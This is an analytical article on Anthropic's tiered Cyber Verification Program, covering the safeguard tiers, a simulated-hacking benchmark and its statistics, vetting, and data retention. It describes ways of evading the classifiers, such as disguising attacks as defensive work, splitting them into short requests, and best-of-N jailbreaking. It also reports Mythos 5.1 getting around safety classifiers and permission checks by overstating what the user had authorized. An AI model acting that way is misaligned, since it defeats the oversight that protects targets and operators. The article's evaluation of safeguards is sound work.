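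The rules are less clear on whether a red team can use Claude to write a realistic ransomware sample, for example to test whether a company could restore its files from backups. Pogorelec reports that the classifiers block deploying ransomware under Red Team Access, and Anthropic's list of uses blocked at every tier includes extortion and mass destruction of data but doesn't name ransomware. Neither quite rules out writing a sample for a rehearsal on a few test machines. But before October, Anthropic prohibited "ransomware code development" for every CVP member, and it most likely still does, because a criminal who got hold of a finished sample could use it just as effectively.

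### A bug bounty hunter with Defense Access

Independent bug bounty hunters may have permission to attack a product, but individuals can apply only for Defense Access, which doesn't include exploit development. A company that runs a bug bounty invites outsiders to look for flaws within published rules, which meets the Usage Policy's authorization requirement. Anthropic also counts independent bounty work as internal use, even though the product belongs to somebody else, so hunters don't need the extra approval that testing firms need for client work.

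This limits what hunters can prove. Claude should help them confirm that a flaw exists and write a clear report. But companies often want to see what an attacker could do with the flaw before deciding how urgent it is and how much to pay. The hunter would have to write that demonstration without Claude, or let the company assess the impact itself.

New members may also do less than hunters could in September. In *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email that Fintable published, Anthropic promised to stop blocking "basic pentesting, red teaming, and bug bounty use cases" by default. Individuals who join now get stronger models, including Mythos, but may not use them for penetration testing or red teaming.

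Hunters who joined before October keep their old terms on their old models. Someone who worked with Opus 5 might validate a flaw on Mythos 5.1 with Defense Access, then switch back to Opus 5 to demonstrate an attack. Opus 5 did well enough in the Firefox test that the older approval may still be more useful for that second step.

Anthropic has a reason to be stricter with individuals, because it can ask a company to run background checks on its testers and control their computers, but has fewer such assurances for a person working alone. The rule still sorts people by employment rather than skill, so an experienced independent hunter gets Defense Access, while a much less experienced person on a company's approved red team can develop exploits. Pogorelec describes individuals as "currently" ineligible for Red Team Access, so this may change.

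### A grid operator without Specialized Access

Anthropic says that running critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, isn't enough to qualify a company for Specialized Access, even though that tier mentions power grids. It says Defense Access suits most operators. Specialized Access is for teams whose job is to test such systems by attacking them. Most people who protect a grid do other work, such as investigating alarms, deciding which flaws to fix first and keeping intruders out.

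If the operator has its own red team, that team can apply for Red Team Access to test the billing system or the office network. The classifiers should still block its tests of high-risk safety systems, even though the operator owns the equipment and can authorize the tests, because that work requires Specialized Access. The operator could apply for that tier and describe the blocked tests, or hire an outside firm that already has the tier and Anthropic's approval to work for clients.

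Anthropic offers another kind of help to operators that don't need to attack their own control systems. *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission* (Anthropic, 2026), published two days after the access program opened, announced a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program. It gives the people who protect operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment) models, on-site engineers and threat research.

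Anthropic treats operators that joined Project Glasswing more generously. *Project Glasswing* (2026) confirms that the company is moving all existing members to Specialized Access. A power company that joined in time may therefore have the fewest blocks, while a very similar company that applies today would normally get Defense Access. The transfer also brings in technology companies such as Apple and Microsoft, whose main business isn't testing power grids or flight systems. They may fit the tier's other purpose, research into the highest-severity techniques, since flaws in their software can affect a great many people. More probably, Anthropic didn't want to take permissions away from its earliest partners.

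### Testing a safety system without causing damage

Power stations have controllers that shut a turbine down before it spins fast enough to destroy itself. A station's owner might reasonably want to test whether an intruder could switch that protection off. With Red Team Access, the classifiers should block this test. A team with Specialized Access could be allowed to run it, but Anthropic prohibits causing physical damage in that tier too.

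The team can obey both rules if it stops once it has shown that the protection *could* fail. It might test a spare controller on a workbench, or wait until the turbine is out of service. Claude may be unable to tell a controller on a bench from one protecting a running turbine, because both can send back the same data, so the people who set up the test have to make sure nothing can break.

The Usage Policy has further rules for machinery that could injure people and systems that can override emergency shutoffs, if they act on Claude's output without human approval. Anthropic requires a qualified person who can watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The machine itself, or a controller that doesn't depend on the model, must also enforce the equipment's safe limits. In the turbine test, the team is trying to defeat the controller that normally enforces those limits, so it would need a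 separate safeguard. The team can avoid these particular requirements by having a qualified person review each command before it runs.

A laboratory might instead want to wreck an old generator it owns, to prove that a flaw is serious. Even if it kept everyone at a safe distance, it would have to do that part of the work without Claude, because Anthropic's ban on causing physical damage has no exception for owners who consent.

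### How the limits differ from those before October

Anthropic used to unlock the same dual-use work for every CVP member, but now divides it among access tiers. Teams that only want to confirm flaws can join at the lowest tier, which requires less evidence and carries less risk for Anthropic, while teams that want to exploit flaws must meet stricter conditions than before.

Dividing access into tiers helps most with ordinary defensive work. Under the old rules, an analyst whose malware research kept triggering the classifiers had to apply for the same permission as a penetration tester. Anthropic can now give that analyst Defense Access without also unlocking exploit development, so it can approve many more people.

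The prohibited activities have changed less, but Anthropic describes them differently. Its old examples, ransomware and bulk copying of data, were specific activities. The current list consists mostly of harmful results and doesn't mention bulk copying. Red teams sometimes need to show that an intruder could have stolen a company's data. Anthropic may now allow this in the higher tiers, or it may have left bulk copying out because the list is only partial. A red team planning such a test would be safer asking Anthropic first, because it could lose its access if it guesses wrong.

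The old rules also left some room for exceptions. Anthropic wrote that members couldn't unlock prohibited work through a "self-serve application", which didn't rule out direct arrangements with an organization. Glasswing was one route to broader access, and Anthropic expected Glasswing's partners to run penetration tests and examine compiled software from the start. Specialized Access turns this kind of arrangement into a tier with a published description, and organizations can now apply without an invitation.

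## What a hacking benchmark showed at each tier

Anthropic tested what its classifiers block in practice by giving Opus 5.5 a series of simulated hacking operations, with safeguards set to match the program's tiers. The model completed none of its attempts without approval and four out of 50 with Defense Access.

### How the benchmark works

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* introduces the benchmark that Anthropic used. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking skills of AI models, argues that most earlier benchmarks set short, separate tasks, such as writing code or analyzing a network. A model can do well on those tasks and still fail when it has to combine them, as an intruder must.

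To build a scenario, Irregular studies a real break-in to learn what the attackers decided at each point and what limited them. It turns these findings into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal and what an attacker needs before each step. Then it builds a new simulated network where a model can try those routes. The network may include login pages, internal wikis, badly configured old systems and monitoring tools that react to an intruder. Some scenarios have simulated employees, who are harder or easier to fool depending on their role, and some hide a password in a meeting recording.

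Irregular keeps the scenarios private, but in one made from these parts, the model might find a list of staff on an old wiki page, write to one of them posing as a colleague, and obtain a password. It would then work out which machines the password opens and use one of them to reach the server it was told to break into. It would also have to keep track of what it had already got into, avoid alerting the monitoring tools, and find another route if the employee got suspicious.

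Irregular describes three levels of difficulty: a single task, one branch of an attack tree, and a full campaign with several possible routes. It also records how attempts fail, such as when a model picks a bad route or loses track of the network's state. Irregular's description doesn't define a pass. Anthropic's tier results classify attempts as blocked or successful, so success probably means reaching the scenario's final goal, with no partial credit.

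Irregular acknowledges that a simulated company can't fully reproduce real defenses or real people, and that the benchmark's scenarios don't thoroughly test several AI models attacking together. The scenarios are private, so a model is unlikely to have seen them in training, but outsiders can't check how realistic they are.

Irregular designed the benchmark to measure how dangerous a model could be, and AI companies first used it for that. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes running it on an OpenAI model, and Anthropic added it to its own tests with Opus 5 in July 2026. With the safeguards off, Opus 5 scored 53.0% and Opus 5.5 scored 67.6%, according to 三村 (2026) in *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開 GPT-6 Astra・Opus 5との性能比較、サイバー能力と安全対策を整理*. In the tier test, Anthropic turned the safeguards back on and used the same benchmark to measure them.

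### Opus 5.5 with and without approval

The tier test had ten challenges, and Opus 5.5 attempted each five times at each setting. The first two rows of the table use the counts Pogorelec reported. The last row shows results from the separate test without safeguards.

| Safeguards on Opus 5.5 | Blocked attempts | Successful attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without CVP approval | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 | 0% |
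| Defense Access | 46 of 50, at some point | 4 | 8% |
| None | None | Not a run of 50 | 67.6% |

Without approval, the model scored zero because it never began the task. The opening instructions presumably made it obvious that the job was an attack, and the classifiers stopped it there. An ordinary customer might do a little better than zero because of the fallback to Opus 4.8.

Under Defense Access, every attempt that the classifiers didn't block succeeded, so the safeguards limited the result far more than the model's skill did. Without safeguards, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6%, which would be about 34 of 50 attempts. Under Defense Access it completed four, so the settings seem to have stopped about 30 attempts that would otherwise have worked, or nearly nine in ten.

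This comparison is rough. No number of successes in 50 attempts comes to 67.6%, so Anthropic must have made a different number of attempts in the test without safeguards, or scored them differently. All four unblocked attempts succeeded, but a model that succeeds 67.6% of the time would succeed four times in a row about one time in five. Attempts that are going badly also tend to last longer, which gives the classifiers more chances to stop them, so some of the 46 blocked attempts would probably have failed anyway.

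The ideal score for Defense Access is zero, because this tier doesn't include penetration testing and the classifiers should have stopped all four of the successful attacks. The 8% therefore doesn't measure how much help a defender gets. Anthropic also ran the benchmark with the settings for Red Team Access. Approved testers are supposed to be able to carry out attacks like these, so the closer the model comes to its 67.6%, the less the classifiers interfere with their work.

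The count of successes also leaves out what the model achieved before it was stopped. If a classifier interrupted an attempt just after the model had found a working password and listed the machines it opens, Anthropic would count that attempt as blocked, but an attacker could continue by hand. An attempt blocked at the second prompt would count the same, though it would have given the attacker almost nothing. Anthropic could distinguish these cases without new runs by reporting how far along the attack tree each of the 46 attempts got.

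### How much 50 attempts can establish

Fifty attempts is a small sample. Four successes in 50 wouldn't be surprising if the true success rate under Defense Access were 5% or 15%. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with the standard Wilson method, runs from about 3% to 19%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95% of repeated experiments.

Zero successes in 50 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all 50 fail is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 6%.

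The gap between the two settings could be due to chance. If both were equally strict and four of the combined 100 attempts got through, all four would fall on the Defense Access side about 6% of the time. Anthropic says it loosens the classifiers for approved teams, so there's little reason to doubt that the settings differ, but these counts are weak evidence of how much.

The 50 attempts include five at each challenge, so they aren't independent, although the calculations above treat them as if they were. If the classifiers miss something about a scenario once, they may well miss it again on the next attempt. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of attempts per challenge and *ρ* measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate *ρ* from the totals. If it were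 0.5, the 50 attempts would count as about 17 independent ones, and the interval for Defense Access would widen to roughly 2% to 30%.

The problem is probably worse for the test without approval. The classifiers blocked every attempt at the first prompt, before the model had done anything that could differ between attempts. If the five attempts at a challenge began with the same instructions, the classifiers evaluated the same text five times. The test then has only ten separate observations. Even though none of the ten got past the classifiers, the true rate of such requests getting through could be as high as about 26%. The classifiers may well do much better than that on blatant requests, but ten such requests are too few to show it.

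The distribution of the four successes across the challenges also matters. If they all came from one challenge, the classifiers would have a gap for a particular kind of attack, and someone who found it could get through most of the time. Anthropic would then need to train the classifiers better on that kind of attack. If the successes came from four different challenges, the classifiers could block every kind of attack, but an attacker who kept trying would probably get through. With an independent 8% chance each time, 20 attempts would give about an 81% chance of at least one success. They would also leave a trail of blocked attempts for Anthropic to notice, so the remedy would be closer attention to accounts that keep trying. Anthropic could show which case applies by publishing the separate counts for the ten challenges.

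### Long attacks and short requests

The 92% block rate under Defense Access applies to long operations, not to single requests. The classifiers check the exchange repeatedly as the model works, and one block ends the attempt, so even a fairly permissive classifier will stop most long attacks.

Suppose each attempt takes 30 steps, every step is equally likely to trigger a block, and any attempt that avoids a block succeeds. A block rate of about 8% per step would then stop 92% of attempts. An attacker who needed help with just five steps would avoid a block about two-thirds of the time. The real chances surely vary from step to step, since reading a wiki page looks more innocent than breaking into a server, but shorter jobs would still be more likely to get through.

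This affects attackers unequally. Irregular expects people with little knowledge of hacking to leave the planning and troubleshooting to the model, while experts use it to build tools and speed up work they already understand. A beginner therefore needs the model to get through the whole operation without a block, whereas an expert can plan the attack alone and ask for help with a few difficult parts in separate conversations. The Defense Access result is fairly reassuring about beginners who get approved, but it provides little evidence about experts.

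Long defensive jobs have the same problem. If the classifiers wrongly blocked just 1% of the steps in legitimate work, they would interrupt about a quarter of 30-step investigations, which an incident responder might reasonably call unusable.

### What the test leaves out

Every challenge in the benchmark is an attack, so the results don't show how often the classifier wrongly blocks defensive work. A classifier that blocked every request would match the real one's score of 50 out of 50 for users without approval, and would beat it under Defense Access. This is a serious omission because Defense Access exists to give defenders fewer interruptions. Anthropic warns members about mistaken blocks but doesn't say how often they happen.

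The test also doesn't seem to include deliberate evasion, since nobody is reported to have reworded the task to get it past the classifiers. A real attacker with Defense Access could convincingly disguise an attack as permitted work, because much of that work involves thinking through what an intruder could do. After a break-in at the hospital, its security team might ask which machines a stolen password opens, so that they can lock those machines first. An intruder with the password would ask the same question. Anthropic has tested the ordinary safeguards against jailbreaks, but those results don't transfer to a tier where the classifiers are meant to allow this question.

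The results also don't cover Mythos 5.1 or Sonnet 5.5, although approved teams can use both with the same permissions. A more capable model might finish an attack in fewer steps, giving the classifiers fewer chances to stop it, but it might also try more ambitious actions that are easier to recognize. Sonnet 5.5 is weaker at hacking than Opus 5.5 and would probably complete fewer attacks if the classifiers treated it identically.

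Models also differ in how they respond to obstacles. According to the September system card, Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These cases and some related behavior made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. But a long hacking scenario gives a model many obstacles and a strong reason to get around them. Anthropic would have to run Mythos 5.1 at each tier to find out whether this behavior changes the result.

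Anthropic ran the tier test itself, on a benchmark that Irregular designed. Independent tests of hacking ability can't check its results if they leave the safeguards out. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), for example, reports that in every run they completed, two OpenAI models broke into the hardest simulated network the British government institute had built. The institute had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and it cautions that the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use. The results are good evidence that safeguards matter, because without them the models can now defeat a network with no deliberately planted way in, but they don't show whether anyone's safeguards work.

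An outside tester would need Anthropic's cooperation to test the tiers as the institute tested the models. CVP members could log blocks on their own permitted work to get a fair idea of the false positives. But to find out what the classifiers miss, they would have to send forbidden requests on purpose, and Anthropic can remove them from the program for that.

### Testing permitted and forbidden work together

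A better test would run the same tasks at every tier, including some that each tier permits and some that it forbids. It would measure how often the classifiers block permitted work and how often they let forbidden work through. Anthropic can easily lower either error rate by letting the other rise, so neither means much on its own.

The table lists five example tasks and the result Anthropic's rules seem to call for at each tier. In all but the last, the person asking has the owner's permission.

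| Task | No approval | Defense | Red Team | Specialized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the faulty code in a login page | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Check whether a known flaw affects the login server | May block | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Write an exploit that takes control of the login server | Block | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Attack the control system of a power grid as a test | Block | Block | Block | Allow |
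| Lock a hospital's files and demand a ransom | Block | Block | Block | Block |

The tasks should come in pairs that are as alike as possible except for the detail that decides whether the tier permits them. For Defense Access, both tasks in a pair might use the hospital's login server, the same crash report and instructions of the same length. One task would be to determine whether the crash affects the hospital's version, and the other would be to write a program that uses the crash to take control of the server. If the classifiers blocked both, they would be reacting to the subject instead of the work requested. If they allowed both, Defense Access would in practice include some of Red Team Access. Without matching, the forbidden tasks might be longer or contain more alarming words, and the classifiers could score well by detecting those differences.

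Skilled testers should then disguise each forbidden task as permitted work, to measure how much the disguise helps. They should also split some tasks into short requests and leave others whole, to test whether long attacks are easier to stop.

The test would need far more than 50 attempts. To estimate a false positive rate of around 5% to within two percentage points, Anthropic would need about 450 permitted tasks at each tier. Showing that the classifiers miss fewer than 1% of forbidden tasks would take about 300 forbidden tasks with no misses. The tasks should all be different, since repeating ten of them many times would recreate the current test's problem. Testing Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, with Fable 5.1 replacing Mythos where there is no approval, would mean 12 combinations of model and setting.

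Anthropic's system cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 already have separate sections on harmful cyber requests, finding vulnerabilities, secure and defensive coding, and how robust the safeguards are. Repeating the tests in those sections with each tier's settings would be a good start. Anthropic could publish the two error rates for each tier and keep the tasks private, as Irregular does with its scenarios, since it might worry that attackers could learn from detailed results which requests get through.

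## The checks that take the place of blocks

For ordinary customers, Anthropic's classifiers check each request as it comes in. Once Anthropic approves a security team, the classifiers block fewer of its requests, and Anthropic relies more on knowing who the team's members are, how well they protect their accounts, and what they do with Claude over the following weeks.

The table shows the main requirements for each tier, according to Anthropic's current help article.

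| Requirement | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Person or business | Business | Business |
| Evidence of security work | A description | Documents such as certificates or test reports | Authority to test critical systems, and details of work that Red Team Access doesn't cover |
| Login | Multi-factor; phishing-resistant from 15 December 2026 | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant, with single sign-on |
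| Staff and equipment | Nothing further | Background checks, company-domain accounts, organization-controlled devices, outbound network controls | The same, plus managed devices with malware protection |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

### Who the applicant is

Anthropic verifies identity to keep out people who apply under a false name. An individual needs a physical government-issued photo ID, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. An organization also gives its legal name, address and business registration number.

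Checking an applicant's passport makes it harder to invent a researcher or use a real one's name. It also gives Anthropic a person to hold responsible, which an email address alone would not. But a passport doesn't reveal intentions, so a criminal who applies under their own name could still pass.

Van de Meer went through an earlier version of the process in September. The identity check was followed by a form about the intended work, then a request for evidence that anyone could look up. Van de Meer offered a long-running blog and some public profiles, and Anthropic's Safeguards team made the decision.

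According to the current help article, applicants for Defense Access only have to verify their identity, describe their work, declare some security measures and accept the terms. Pogorelec reports that individual researchers qualify with a record of reporting vulnerabilities, so Anthropic probably still checks for one, though it can't check thoroughly if it means to answer within two days. At this tier, Anthropic mainly confirms that the applicant is a real person or business, and learns much less about their skill at security.

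### Whether the applicant does the work

Someone can give their real name and still have no legitimate reason to write exploits, so Anthropic asks for more from organizations that want Red Team Access. The requirements depend on the kind of organization.

A company with its own red team has to show that it takes security seriously in general, either with a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, or with a paid bug bounty program that has run for at least a year. It names the testing team and its leader, and confirms that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It also has to show that the testers are competent, through professional certifications, published research or a redacted test report. Government red teams don't have to provide the evidence about the wider organization.

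An established testing firm needs only one item in its own name, such as accreditation by a body like CREST or a recent CVE credit. CVE is the public catalog of known vulnerabilities, and a credit names the person or organization that found a vulnerability.

The CVE credit may be easier to get than Anthropic intends. Any customer may use Opus 5.5 to search source code for flaws, so a new firm could point the model at an open-source project, report what it finds and apply with the credit. This would help the project, but the firm would have shown less skill than a credit used to require. Anthropic can still discount such evidence, since it warns that meeting the listed conditions doesn't guarantee approval.

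A smaller firm that has none of these proofs must meet four conditions together:

- it registered as a business at least a year ago;
- it publishes information about its testing services;
- it has at least two testers with offensive security certifications;
- it can supply a redacted contract or test report, or a client reference, from the past 12 months.

A front company that criminals set up last month would fail the checks, but one they set up two years ago might pass. The conditions also exclude some honest applicants. Even a skilled consultant who works alone can't supply two certified testers, and would need a CVE credit or an accreditation in the firm's name instead.

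### Whether the person logging in is the one Anthropic approved

Vetting doesn't help if a thief can log in as the approved tester. Multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, makes this harder, but the common version can still be phished. If an employee types a password and a six-digit code into a fake login page, the thief can enter both on the real page a few seconds later. Phishing-resistant methods, such as a physical security key, work only on the genuine site, so the fake page can't collect everything the thief needs to log in.

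Software usually logs in with an API key, a long password that a program sends with its requests. Developers sometimes leave these keys in shared files, and anyone who copies one can use it. Anthropic therefore requires Defense Access members to replace their keys at least every seven days. Someone who steals a new key can still use it for up to a week, which is plenty of time to have a model write an exploit.

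On 15 December 2026, Anthropic will tighten both rules for Defense Access by requiring phishing-resistant login and banning long-lived keys. It recommends replacing the keys with Workload Identity Federation. A program then proves its identity through a service the organization already trusts, such as its cloud provider, and receives a credential that soon expires, so there is no long-lived key to steal.

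Anthropic asks organizations to "attest" to these measures, or declare that they are in place, and doesn't confirm all of them itself. It does enforce the rule on keys in the Claude Console, where API customers manage their accounts. A workspace, which is a separate area for one team or project, stays inactive until its settings comply, and organizations in the two higher tiers must turn off API keys there altogether. Anthropic can also check whether a user's email address belongs to the company.

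Anthropic can see much less of the rest. It can't tell from an account whether the company ran background checks on its testers, whether it controls their laptops, or whether its network limits where those laptops can send data. These measures protect against a dishonest employee or an infected home computer, which a better login wouldn't stop. The help article doesn't mention audits. A false declaration would give Anthropic good grounds to remove a member, but Anthropic would probably discover it only after something had gone wrong.

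### How far the access can spread

The limits of 75 and 25 users keep the higher tiers from spreading through a company. Everyone who can administer the account counts toward the limit. If a company exceeds it, every workspace loses its reduced safeguards until the number is back within the limit.

A limit of 75 people barely constrains a firm with ten testers. The rule that a company may add only people on the team it named in its application probably matters more. Neither rule limits how much work each person does, so one approved tester could presumably run many Claude agents at once.

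Defense Access has no default limit. Anthropic advises companies to give no access to people who don't do security work, but on its Team plan, approval applies to every user and the company can't limit it to some of them. A ten-person company on that plan would have to move to an Enterprise or API account to avoid giving its bookkeeper the same reduced safeguards as its security engineer.

Approval also applies only to the account that received it. A researcher who gets it for a private account doesn't have it on a work account, and a company with several Anthropic organizations has to apply for each one.

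Clients are a larger gap because they haven't passed any of these checks. A firm needs a second approval for client work and has to apply separately for each service or product. It has to explain who operates the model and what the customer receives, and name a company officer who takes responsibility. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week and can remove firms that serve customers without this approval.

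In a managed service, only vetted staff prompt the model, so a client can't steer it toward an attack. A client could do that in a product with a prompt box, which is probably why Anthropic doesn't accept such products yet, though it gives no reason.

Some platforms built on Claude can already avoid this problem by sending a customer an enrollment link. The customer then applies to Anthropic directly for Defense Access or Red Team Access, so the checks still apply to the person who writes the prompts. If Cursor offers such links, the developer who complained on its forum needed one.

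### What members do after approval

Applicants can lie to pass vetting, or decide to misuse the models after they are accepted. Anthropic therefore requires members to let it store their prompts and Claude's answers, so that it can check them for misuse later.

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes a similar rule that has applied to all business use of Mythos-class models, including Fable, since 9 June. Under that rule, Anthropic keeps the data for 30 days. The program also requires retention for Opus and Sonnet, although customers who use those models outside the program don't have to accept it.

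Anthropic argues that some attacks are visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one works. A check that examines each prompt separately and keeps no record of it can't detect this pattern.

The argument is stronger for approved teams. An exploit request from an ordinary customer is suspicious on its own, but sending such requests is part of a penetration tester's job. A pattern across requests might reveal a bad tester, such as three weeks of work on one client's network followed by a night spent on a company that never came up before. Stored conversations could also expose an expert who splits an attack into short, harmless-looking questions to avoid the classifiers.

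By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, which creates an entry in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. If an attacker spread a campaign over several months, much of the record might therefore be gone before the campaign ended.

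If Anthropic finds a violation, it can narrow or withdraw the member's access at any time, "in our sole discretion". That prevents further misuse of the models, but an exploit that somebody has already saved still works. The classifiers, when they succeed, prevent the exploit from being created. Anthropic has accepted some delay in catching members who misuse their access in exchange for interrupting legitimate members less often.

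### What retention costs firms with confidential data

*Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, describes the program as a trade in which security specialists accept closer surveillance of their work and get Claude without its filters. The article overstates what they get, since every tier keeps some blocks, but the surveillance is a real drawback.

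Many companies were already unhappy about the data retention requirement before the program expanded. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data would break privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The regulation lets companies use outside data processors under suitable contracts, so retention is not always unlawful, but arranging those contracts can take a lot of work.

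Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes some of that work. A company that lets one more supplier hold its data may have to notify all its customers and change their contracts. Other rules govern who may look at the material. A law firm can't casually let an outside reviewer read privileged documents, even to clear a false alarm.

Security teams have another reason to worry, because their conversations can include a company's unfixed flaws and working exploits for them. A month of such conversations from many companies would be worth stealing. Anthropic lets eligible organizations encrypt the data with their own keys, which should reduce this risk but probably can't remove it while Anthropic's systems still need to analyze the text.

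### The exemption and its planned replacement

Some business customers have zero data retention (ZDR), which means Anthropic normally discards their prompts and answers after processing them. When van de Meer applied in September, the program excluded these customers. Now an organization that Anthropic has exempted from retention on Fable or Mythos can use every model in the program without retention, but only for internal work. A testing firm whose banking clients forbid retention therefore seems unable to use its access on their systems.

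Anthropic still keeps some information about exempt customers. According to its privacy documentation, it retains the results of its safety classifiers under ZDR agreements, and it may store data where needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. It would usually know that a classifier had fired, but it wouldn't have the conversation that triggered it.

Anthropic argues that checking each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough to catch the most sophisticated misuse. Yet this is how it checks exempt members of the program, even though they have fewer blocks. It presumably accepts the risk because they are business customers it already knows and because it regards the exemption as temporary.

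Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is meant to replace it. A customer can store the conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of them. The systems look for attempts to develop attack tools and signs of a stolen login, among other things. The table compares the arrangements, with all optional EFS features turned on.

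| Arrangement | Where the conversations are | Who reviews a flag | Use in the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard retention | With Anthropic, or with some cloud providers | Approved Anthropic staff | The default |
| Zero retention | Normally nowhere | Usually nobody can see the full conversation | Exempt organizations, internal work only |
| EFS | The customer's own cloud account | The customer's staff | Eligible organizations, once generally available |

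Anthropic says it designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest US banks. It charges nothing for the system, but customers have staffing costs and pay their cloud provider for storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says that for a regulated firm, "the alert queue is now yours to staff."

Sending alerts to the customer works well when an account has been stolen. A bank's security staff can phone the employee and ask whether they made the strange requests at 3 a.m. Alerts work less well when the threat comes from the customer, since at a two-person testing firm, the person who receives the alert may well be the one who caused it. How much this matters depends on which organizations Anthropic admits to EFS. A large bank with a separate compliance department is a much safer choice than a small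 firm that nobody else supervises.

EFS does not yet seem to be generally available. Anthropic's sign-up page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, describes a phased rollout to eligible customers that aims for broad availability this fall. Its developer documentation, *API and data retention*, lists EFS among the arrangements that the company "now offers" and calls the older kind of zero retention "legacy". But the program's help article, which Anthropic updated after releasing Mythos 5.2 in November, still describes general availability as a future step. Most likely some customers have EFS and others are waiting.

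The delay most affects customers of Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of flagged conversations, which the program requires by default. Until EFS is available, Bedrock customers need an exemption to join.

### The US government's part in Specialized Access

Anthropic reviews every application for the highest tier "in depth in collaboration with the US government" and sets no target for how long the review takes. The help article doesn't specify which agency takes part, which parts of an application it sees, or whether it can veto one.

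A government may know things about an applicant that Anthropic can't find out, such as a link to a foreign intelligence service. It also has an interest in who learns to break into power grids. The arrangement is harder for applicants abroad to accept. The US government helps review applications, so a European team that tests its country's grid would have to tell a foreign government what kinds of attack it wants to practice on that grid.

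The June suspension had already shown that the US government could decide who uses these models. The Commerce Department ordered it through export controls, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first allowed Mythos 5 back for "certain trusted partners" in a letter reported by Fortune (2026). Red Hot Cyber's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos 5 for Critical US Organizations* (2026) identifies these partners as US organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

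The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those that lost access. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) found that the US companies Cisco and Dragos could still use the older Mythos Preview while ENISA could not. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after Brussels had negotiated for it, according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026). The June order applied to foreign users as a group, whatever they had done with the models, so following the program's rules carefully wouldn't protect a foreign member from another order like it.

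Members of Project Glasswing avoid much of the new review when they move to Specialized Access. Pogorelec reports that they don't need reapproval for the models they already use, which suggests that they may need it for later ones. Many of the first members of Specialized Access, the tier with the strictest entry rules, therefore probably never had to meet those rules.

### Who decides which defenders get the best tools

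Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. Axios argued in June that they now also compete on access to AI models, which gives power to the companies that grant it. By then, organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Axios also pointed out that selective access is good business for AI companies, because they can sell a dangerous product while keeping it away from the public.

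Acceptance already has some marketing value. The trade press covered ArmorCode's acceptance into the original program in August, as Lagonsin's report shows. Two of Glasswing's launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products and services. They now move into the highest tier automatically, but still need separate approval before using that access for customers.

The October rules address part of the objection. A firm can now apply without being important enough for Anthropic to invite it. Anthropic publishes the kinds of evidence it wants, and firms can choose among them. Some, such as CREST accreditation and ISO certificates, are available well outside the US. Joining costs nothing beyond a paid Claude account, though the security measures may be expensive. Firms that fail can apply again after seven days, which helps if the problem was a missing document or the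 wrong type of account.

Waiting for approval is a bigger problem for small firms than it appears from the rules. Anthropic says Red Team reviews are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. Applicants who qualify for Defense Access get it while they wait, but a penetration testing firm can't do its main job with that. A large company can get through a slow month, but a firm with four testers may lose a contract to a competitor that was approved first.

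The rules also leave the final decision with Anthropic. It promises applicants an email with the outcome, but not an explanation, and it also reviews any second application. A firm that suspects Anthropic of favoring its larger customers has nobody else to appeal to. Figures on approvals and waiting times by country and firm size would let outsiders judge whether the suspicion was fair.

Some people outside the large companies object to the vetting, but Van de Meer, a lone researcher in Germany, supported it and passed quickly. That was under the old rules, and the same application today could lead only to Defense Access.

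When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April, it wrote that an independent body of private and public organizations "might be the ideal home" for large cybersecurity projects like this one. It didn't say that the body should approve individual users, but such a body could at least hear appeals from firms that Anthropic had rejected. In October Anthropic kept control of the combined program, and the US government is the only outside party with an announced role in approvals.

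## Whether defenders gain from the access

The case for the Cyber Verification Program rests on four premises:

1. The default blocks stop useful defensive work.
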